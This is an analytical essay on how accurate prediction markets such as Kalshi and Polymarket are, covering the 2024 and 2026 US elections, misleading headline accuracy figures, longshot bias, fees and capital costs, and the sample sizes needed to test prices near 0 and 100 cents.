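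Crane and Strumpf conclude that Kalshi outperformed the leading forecasters "decisively". The presidential figures are too weak to justify that word, because all thirty daily scores depend on one result. The models gave Trump about a 50% chance throughout the month, while Kalshi's price for him averaged about 57%. Trump won, so Kalshi scored about 0.43², or 0.185, and the models about 0.25. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models still about 0.25. The profit test also depends on that one result, because the models' followers kept buying Harris.

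The seven battleground states, all of which Trump won, add fewer than seven independent tests because an error in the polls tends to affect similar states together. The ranking of the markets may also partly reflect luck. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, the highest of any market, while one trader was building a position there reportedly worth more than $30 million. If those purchases raised the price, they also improved Polymarket's score.

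The Senate races provide a better test because the winners came from both parties, and Kalshi's and FiveThirtyEight's scores differed by only 0.004. FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate in the House districts. A trader who followed its forecasts there would have earned 58 cents per dollar, and Kalshi's score of 0.241 was hardly better than the score from predicting 50% every time. Kalshi opened the House contracts only six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for the two main presidential contracts. Thin trading may explain the inaccurate prices, but Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

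### Signs of inefficiency

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) gives a less favorable account of the same election. It covers more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign and reports that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

These percentages are not directly comparable. According to the revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?*, the 93% describes prices on the eve of the election, when forecasting is easiest, while the other two are averages over all active political markets. The exchanges also listed different kinds of contracts. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), by a colleague of Clinton and Huang, notes that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word. Those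 were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

PredictIt can lead on this measure and still trail the other markets in Crane and Strumpf's table. In a count of correct predictions, a correct forecast of 53% counts as much as one of 95%, but the 95% forecast gets a better Brier score. PredictIt's price for Trump averaged 53%, just on the right side of 50%.

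Clinton and Huang mainly criticize the markets' efficiency, meaning whether prices reflect all available information, including prices on other exchanges. Contracts on the same outcome had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were only loosely related. On 62 of the last 65 days before the election, the prices of the Harris and Trump contracts did not add up to $1. In the national presidential markets, prices that rose one day often fell soon afterwards, as if traders had overreacted.

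Some of these gaps may only reflect spreads, fees and the cost of moving money, and matter little for accuracy. The reversals are more serious, because changes in a correct price should not tend to reverse. Still, a price that fluctuates by two points a day can be a better forecast than a steady price that is ten points off.

The exchanges' forecasts were not independent either. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) examined which of nine betting platforms moved first during the 2024 campaign, and credited Polymarket and Betfair with nearly 85% of the new information that entered prices. If the others were largely following those two, the fact that several markets beat the models is closer to one success than to several.

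### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found the markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign. They did better near election day, as polls and forecasts went out of date.

*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities of Democratic control. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the competing models.

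| Forecaster | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

The markets ranked in the middle of the forecasters. On the Senate, Silver Bulletin's Brier score was 0.03, the two markets' scores were about 0.06, and The Economist's was 0.25. As with Trump in 2024, the ranking only reflects how strongly each forecaster favoured the winning side. Individual races provide more evidence, and Morris ranks FiftyPlusOne above the markets on those too. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), Morris reports that the newspaper's analysis reached a similar conclusion.

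People also did slightly better than prices in one comparison. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared Polymarket's probabilities for 16 races on the day before the vote with those of superforecasters, people the forecasting company selects for their past accuracy. Lower scores are better. Assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. With a Republican win there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

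About two fifths of the first gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%. Another third comes from Ohio and Michigan. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Polymarket about the Democrat in all three states, and the Democrat won each one. If Republicans had done well, the same optimism would have made the superforecasters' forecasts less accurate. Because results in the sixteen races tend to move in the same direction, they provide much less evidence about accuracy than sixteen unrelated races would.

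In the 2022 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than Polymarket, PredictIt and two other market-based sources, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*. The markets did better on the presidency in 2024, and neither markets nor models had a clear lead for most of 2026. There have been too few national elections to say which is better in general. The two are also hard to separate, because traders read the polls and the models. Fisher (2026) points out in *US midterms 2026* that both kinds of forecast rest directly or indirectly on polls and on the record of past polling errors. A large new polling error would probably make both less accurate.

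### What one lost race proves

The markets' most obvious miss of the midterms was the South Carolina Senate race. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) reported that on the afternoon of election day, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave the Republican senator, Darline Graham, a 70% chance of winning. Annie Andrews beat her, becoming the first Democrat to win a Senate seat in the state in 28 years.

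A critic had some reason to doubt the price beforehand. Four days before the vote, Rahman (2026) reported in *Five Senate races that are tightening before midterms* that Graham stood at 73% on Polymarket but led the polling average by only 2.7 points. Suppose the critic put her true chance of winning at 50%. Her defeat was then 50% likely if the critic was right and 30% likely if the market was, a likelihood ratio of 1.67. Someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the critic a 62.5% chance of being right. Reaching 95% would take about six such defeats in a row, in unrelated races.

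The same calculation applies when a market turns out to be right. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* considers the 2024 presidential election, in which real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning and several other forecasters gave him 50%. Its author had been 90% confident that 50% was the better estimate. Trump's victory was 1.2 times as likely if the markets' estimate was right, so that confidence should fall only to 88%.

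When a favourite loses, a more extreme price is stronger evidence that the price was wrong. Francesca Hong lost in Wisconsin at a price of about 95%. If that price was right, she had about a 5% chance of losing, but if her true chance of winning was 60%, a loss was eight times as likely. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article on surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. Three misses chosen after the event are weak evidence without a count of the favourites that won.

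### Why "90% accurate" can mean very little

Polymarket has claimed 90.4% accuracy a month before markets resolve. After the midterms, an unnamed person familiar with the matter said Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026).

Accuracy figures usually give the share of contracts whose price was on the right side of 50%. That share depends mainly on how easy the questions are. If an exchange lists 100 coin tosses at 50 cents, a trader who picks a side each time will be right about half the time. If it lists 100 events with a 2% chance at 2 cents each, its prices will be on the right side about 98 times, even though both sets of prices match the true probabilities exactly.

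Most questions on Polymarket are easy in this sense. Since 74% of its settled Yes/No markets resolved No, always predicting No would have been right 74% of the time. If the 90.4% covers a similar mix of contracts, prices were wrong about 63% less often than that rule would have been. That is a real improvement, but much less impressive than 90% accuracy on questions where both answers are equally likely. The average also doesn't show the errors on events that did happen, such as many of the military strikes in Fan and colleagues' sample.

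Races with many candidates inflate the figure further. Suppose an exchange lists a separate contract on each of twenty candidates, the favourite trades at 30 cents, and an outsider wins. All twenty prices were below 50 cents, so nineteen count as correct, and the exchange can report 95% accuracy even though its favourite lost. Bell, a website that tracks Kalshi and Polymarket, counts elections rather than contracts. In mid-2026 it credited the two exchanges with picking the winner in 85.9% of the elections that both covered.

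Safe seats could have raised the 98% figure in the same way. If 400 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives were certain and a forecaster tossed a coin for the other 35, about 96% of the predictions would be right. To judge an accuracy claim, a reader needs to know which contracts it covers, how long before the outcome the prices were taken, and how accurate a simple rule would be on the same contracts.

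### Whether more trading makes prices more accurate

Most comparisons have not found busier markets to be more accurate, although in theory they should be, because larger profits attract people who do research. Clinton and Huang found that markets with more trading were no more accurate after controlling for the type of event, and in Fan and colleagues' geopolitical sample, heavily traded markets gave no extra warning. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, politics had the most trades per contract of any subject on Kalshi but the worst calibration. The theory does fit Kalshi's House district contracts, which were its most thinly traded election contracts and had poor prices.

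In Kalshi's political markets, the largest trades also took place at the least accurate prices. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. This difference remained when the analysis resampled whole events, though the range of estimates was then very wide. The difference was much less certain on Polymarket and absent in sport.

These comparisons cannot show how extra trading affects a given contract. People bet most on contests that are important and hard to call, which makes busy markets look worse than they are. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that four congressional races in the 2026 campaign each drew several times as much money as any other: the Senate contests in Texas, Maine and Michigan, and Thomas Massie's House seat in Kentucky. A fair test would compare races that were equally close but attracted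 different amounts of money.

Who trades may matter more for accuracy than how much money is traded. On Polymarket, ten accounts placed 17% of the money bet on congressional races, so a large total may not reflect many opinions. Crane and Strumpf argue that a few active traders are enough to make prices accurate if they care about profit. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male and half were under 30, yet its prices showed no sign of favouring the candidate those traders preferred. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas was unrelated to which side they took.

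That is good evidence that the busiest traders were not simply backing their own party, but weaker evidence that they were better forecasters. The most active group, with more than 5,000 trades each, earned the highest returns, but it had also put 64% of its money in the main contracts on Trump. Its profits, like the markets' Brier scores, depend heavily on the result of one election, however many trades were made on it.

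## Whether prices near 0 and 100 can be trusted

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves out every trade below 5 cents or above 95 when it calculates calibration slopes, so the slopes don't show whether contracts at 1 cent pay out about 1% of the time, or those at 99 cents about 99% of the time. Research on horse racing gives a reason to doubt that they do, because bettors there have long lost more on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern known as longshot bias.

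### Kalshi's cheapest contracts

In *Makers and Takers* (2026), Bürgi, Deng and Whelan looked for this bias in Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. They used 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events, leaving out those that were open for less than a day or attracted less than $1,000 in trading. For each contract, they took the last price before the market closed and, where available, prices from up to ten days earlier. Counting Yes and No separately, they had 313,972 prices, about two thirds of which were at 10 cents or less, or at 90 cents or more.

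Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. At 5 cents, a loss of that size would mean about 2% of contracts come true. Buyers who paid more than 50 cents made small profits. The same pricing error is a much larger percentage of the stake at low prices than at high ones. If a 5-cent contract comes true 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40%, while buyers of the opposite side at 95 cents gain about 2%.

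The 60% is an average over prices from 1 to 10 cents, so it doesn't show how often 1-cent contracts came true. Bürgi and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the profit on Yes contracts, in cents:

profit = −1.736 + 0.034 × price.

At 5 cents, the line gives a success rate of 3.4%, or a loss of about 31%. Contracts at 1 to 3 cents therefore probably lost well over 60%, bringing the average loss for the whole group up to that level. The line can't be used at 1 cent because it gives a success rate below zero there.

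People who accepted a standing offer had an average return of −31.5% across all prices, compared with −9.6% for those who posted one. Both averages can be negative because they count every contract equally, whatever its price. When a 5-cent contract loses, its buyer loses 100%, but the person on the other side, who paid 95 cents, gains only about 5%. Buyers of the cheapest contracts lost money even when they posted the offer, while those who posted offers to buy at 50 cents or more earned an average of 2.6%.

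The bias appeared at every level of trading volume and on each of the ten days before closing. The bias may be shrinking. The slope of the fitted line would be zero if prices were accurate across the whole range, and it fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025.

### Polymarket's mixed results

There is more evidence from Polymarket, but it is less clear. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed about 588 million trades up to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until resolution, then averaged the results in several ways.

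| What counts equally | Below 5 cents | Below 10 cents | 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −17.9% | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each contract | −0.5% | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each event, with its contracts combined | +8.0% | +4.1% | +0.4% |

Favourites earned a small return under every method, but returns on longshots ranged from a large loss to a gain, depending on the method. Longshots did worst in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money. Someone who bet the same small sum on longshots in each event would have made money, although the actual buyers lost money.

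The same data test prices around 1 cent more directly. Buyers spent $273.6 million on 23.4 billion contracts at prices below 10 cents, an average of 1.17 cents each. About 0.94% of those contracts paid $1. The uncertainty range for that rate is roughly 0.6% to 1.3%, which includes the 1.17% implied by the average price. On Polymarket as a whole, very cheap contracts paid out nearly as often as their prices implied.

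That average combines subjects with very different returns. Buyers of longshots lost 46% of what they spent in politics, 72% in finance and 13% in cryptocurrency. In sport they gained 18%, though the range runs from −75% to +111%.

### Why longshots might cost too much

Some people may buy a longshot as they would a lottery ticket, accepting a likely loss for a small chance of a large prize. To find such buyers, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by the share of their earlier spending that went on longshots, adjusting for how active they were and which subjects they traded. The top tenth supplied 27% of the next month's longshot spending, so some accounts do buy longshots habitually. These accounts lost 22.0%, compared with 20.3% for the others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take the similar losses as evidence against the idea that a distinct group with unusual tastes sustains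 the bias. The similar losses are weaker evidence against the taste itself, because people who pay the same prices lose at the same rate whatever their motives. The results for sport are stronger evidence against this explanation, since a taste for large prizes should show up there too.

A second possibility is that people honestly overestimate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree, and their average belief about an event with true chance π is

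π + β × (0.5 − π).

If β is zero, the average belief is correct, and the model predicts that people who post offers should earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, but they actually lost money on them. The model fits the data best with β between 0.06 and 0.12, which means a modest error for mid-range probabilities but a large one for very low ones. With β at 0.09, traders on average give a 1% event a 5.4% chance and an impossible event a 4.5% chance. Beliefs that high are hard to reconcile with the many contracts that trade at 1 or 2 cents, so the model describes broad price bands better than the extremes.

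On Polymarket, the largest errors were also in the middle. Contracts at 35 to 40 cents came true 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those at 60 to 65 cents came true 7.3 points more often. Below 10 cents, the error was at most about half a point, and the lowest prices switched between too high and too low from one cent to the next. If the errors came mainly from traders exaggerating tiny chances, those prices should be consistently too high.

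The minimum price step can produce the same losses even when traders judge the odds correctly. Bergring's Aalto University thesis attributes longshot bias to price steps and fees, not behaviour. Kalshi's prices moved in whole cents during the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, so anyone who bought a contract with a 0.2% chance of paying out paid at least 1 cent and lost at least 80% on average. This probably explains part of the heavy losses on Kalshi, especially at prices recorded just before closing, when many outcomes were almost certain.

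The minimum price can't explain all the losses, because people who accepted offers on Kalshi typically also lost heavily at 11 to 20 cents, far above that minimum. On Polymarket, the loss per dollar was 23.8% (uncertainty range 12.8% to 34.7%) for purchases between 2 and 10 cents, slightly larger than when the extremes were included.

Fees add to buyers' losses and discourage sellers. In the period studied, Kalshi charged whoever accepted an offer

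0.07 × P × (1 − P)

dollars per contract, with P as the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. People who posted offers paid nothing until April 2025. Someone who bought 100 contracts at 1 cent paid 7 cents on top of $1. Buying 100 No contracts at 99 cents cost the same 7 cents, out of a possible profit of $1. For a single No contract at 99 cents, rounding raised the fee to 1 cent, which took the whole profit.

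Later fees appear similar. Using data up to March 2026, Bartlett and O'Hara report fees of 0.07 to 1.75 cents per contract for accepting an offer, which match the formula at prices of 1 cent and 50 cents. They also report fees of 0.02 to 0.44 cents for posting offers in some markets since April 2025. In its help centre, Kalshi says only that the fee depends on expected earnings, and refers customers to a separate schedule for the formula.

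Fees are too small to explain a 60% loss, and longshots also lost money in Polymarket markets with no reported fee. The average loss there was 5.2% counting each contract equally and 20.8% counting each dollar equally, although the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Money that is tied up

A trader who thinks a longshot is overpriced can buy No and wait. Suppose No costs 99 cents and the contract has six months to run. If No wins, the trader earns 1 cent on 99, or about 1%. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn about 2% in the same time with no risk. The trader is therefore better off saving the money than correcting the price, even if the event is certain not to happen.

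Let q be the true chance of the event, r the yearly interest rate available elsewhere and t the time to payment in years. Buying No is worthwhile only if Yes costs more than

1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r × t)

dollars. The table gives this limit with interest at 4%, before fees and any reward for risk.

| Time to payment | Limit if the event is impossible | Limit if its true chance is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 cents | 0.3 cents |
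| 1 month | 0.3 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 6 months | 2.0 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 4.0 cents |

With six months left, a contract could stay at 2 cents even if the event's true chance was only 0.2%. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the real example of Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, in which No traded at around 96 cents for months, leaving Yes at about 4 cents. The table gives about the same price for an impossible event a year away, so 4 cents doesn't have to mean a 4% chance.

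The gap should shrink if an exchange pays interest on money in open positions. If it paid the full 4%, the trader would give up no interest by holding No, and the limit would fall to the true chance.

Having money tied up until a market closes explains why traders don't correct a high price, but not why anyone pays it. The effect is also small over short periods. Bürgi and colleagues used prices from the last ten days before closing, when interest justifies an error of only about a tenth of a cent. They contrast their results with an earlier study of Intrade, which found that longshots were overpriced long before closing but not shortly before it, as tied-up money would cause. On Polymarket, even longshots due to close within a day of purchase lost 10.9% of the money spent on them.

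Another test uses Polymarket events in which only one outcome can win. In some of these events, a trader can use the same dollar to back sales of Yes on every outcome. If a shortage of cash kept longshots expensive, they should be cheaper in those events. But longshot buyers lost 25.8% of the money they spent there, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. The events differ in other ways, and the uncertainty ranges for both figures include zero, so this doesn't show that reusing money makes the bias worse. It also doesn't support the idea that tied-up money is the main cause.

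Bürgi and colleagues suggest several reasons why professionals had not collected the small profits on favourites. The markets were small, with an average of about $526,000 traded per contract even in the busiest tenth. The returns were also risky, since posting offers at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average with a standard deviation of 33%. Many traders may also not have known about the pattern before it was published.

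### How many contracts a test needs

Among 10,000 independent contracts correctly priced at 1 cent, about 100 should come true, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10.

If 10,000 independent contracts are correctly priced at 1 cent on the dollar, about 100 should pay out, with a standard deviation of about 10. If only 80 do, the shortfall is two standard deviations, just enough to suggest that the price was too high. It therefore takes about 10,000 independent contracts to detect that a 1-cent contract is really worth 0.8 cents.

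A larger error is easier to find. If the true chance is 0.2%, the expected number of successes in 10,000 contracts is 20, give or take 4.5, far below the 100 expected at 1%. Even 1,000 contracts are usually enough to tell the two apart. A researcher could decide on 1% if at least five come true and on 0.2% otherwise. That rule would be wrong about 5% of the time if the true chance was 0.2%, and about 3% if it was 1%.

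With 100 contracts, the test is much weaker. The chance of seeing no successes is 37% if the true chance of success is 1% and 82% if it is 0.2%, so seeing none barely favours the lower figure.

A single contract is even weaker evidence of whether such prices are accurate. If somebody chose it in advance and it then jumped, the jump is five times as likely with a true chance of 1% as with 0.2%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be 83% confident in the 1%. But if nine out of ten contracts at 1 cent really have a 0.2% chance, and only one in ten has a 1% chance, then even after a jump the probability that the contract had a 0.2% chance is 64%.

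Contracts on the same event provide far less evidence about accuracy than independent ones. If 10,000 contracts priced at 1 cent come in 1,000 groups of ten that always settle the same way, the expected number of successes is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 31. The sample then provides only as much evidence as 1,000 independent contracts. In an election where a hundred candidates each trade at 1 cent and one of them must win, exactly 1% of the contracts will succeed however badly traders have judged the individual candidates, so that match between price and success rate isn't evidence of accuracy.

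The range for Polymarket's longshot loss is wide because a few events attracted so much money that their outcomes dominate the result. Even with about 101 million purchases below 10 cents, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's range for the average return per dollar runs from −47% to +8%.

### When prices above 95 cents collapse

A Yes contract at 95 cents fails exactly when the No contract, at about 5 cents, pays out. So if longshots are overpriced, near-certain contracts should fail less often than their prices imply. When each contract is counted equally, Polymarket contracts in every one-cent band from 95 cents up succeeded more often than their prices implied, by 0.11 to 1.14 percentage points. For example, fewer than 3% of contracts at 97 cents failed.

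These figures could miss brief false alarms. Suppose Yes jumps to 97 cents on a mistaken report, a few people buy it, and No later trades heavily at 97 cents before winning. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combine all purchases in that price band, on both sides, so the successful purchases of No would far outnumber the failed purchases of Yes.

Average accuracy across prediction markets doesn't necessarily apply to weather contracts. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents succeeded about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. In July 2026, a trader who bought No against such favourites in the last twelve hours would have won only 21% of the time but earned 51% after fees. That return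 is very uncertain, with a range of 2% to 103% from 184 trades, and it ignores spreads. Buying No against longshots one to two days ahead won 98% of the time but lost 0.2% after fees. The study of favourites stops at 95 cents, so it doesn't show whether prices of 98 or 99 cents were also too high.

One well-documented collapse from above 95 cents also concerns the weather. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether Dallas would get more than 2 inches of rain in January 2026. On January 25, Yes cost 98 cents and No cost 5. The contract resolved No a week later, so each No contract returned twenty times its price.

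Before the collapse, weather forecasts contradicted the price, and Gemini 3, a Google language model, put the chance at 22%. The contract for more than 3 inches of rain also had a higher price than the one for more than 2, even though any month with more than 3 inches also has more than 2. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* suggests thin trading or slow updating as possible causes. Even so, No was on sale at 5 cents, which means someone was offering 95 cents for Yes.

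Kalshi's contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl came close to the same level. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, it opened at 62 cents on February 3, 2026 and briefly reached 95, then dropped to around 40 after heavy buying of No the next day, and it resolved No. They attribute the rise to speculation by people without information. A disputed ruling can also make a near-certain price wrong, even when everybody agrees on the facts.

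### The price just after a jump

No published study appears to have counted how many contracts that jumped from near zero to near certainty then failed. Fan and colleagues timed how quickly prices settled above 90% after the first news report, but they included only events that happened, so their sample contains no false alarms.

Sports prices offer indirect evidence. Angelini and De Angelis found that Kalshi's basketball prices at first moved too little. Later prices made up more of the shortfall when it followed a striking play, such as a change of lead. This suggests that a price just after clear news is more likely to be too low than too high. But most of these moves were only a few percentage points, and there was no doubt that the play had happened, whereas a news report can be wrong.

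Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed Polymarket purchases made at 90 cents or more by people who had posted offers. On average, trading prices were almost unchanged after five minutes and after an hour, and 0.3% higher after a day. By resolution, the contracts had gained 1.9%. So high prices as a group did not tend to fall back. The sample covers about a quarter of the money spent on such purchases, and it mixes new jumps with contracts that had been near $1 for weeks.

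A direct test would be to find every contract that rose from below 5 cents to above 95 within an hour, record its price ten minutes later, and count how many resolved No. The test would need a large sample. If every recorded price were 97 cents and the true chance of Yes were 97%, about 30 of 1,000 independent jumps should resolve No, give or take 5. With only 100 jumps, there would be a 5% chance that none did.
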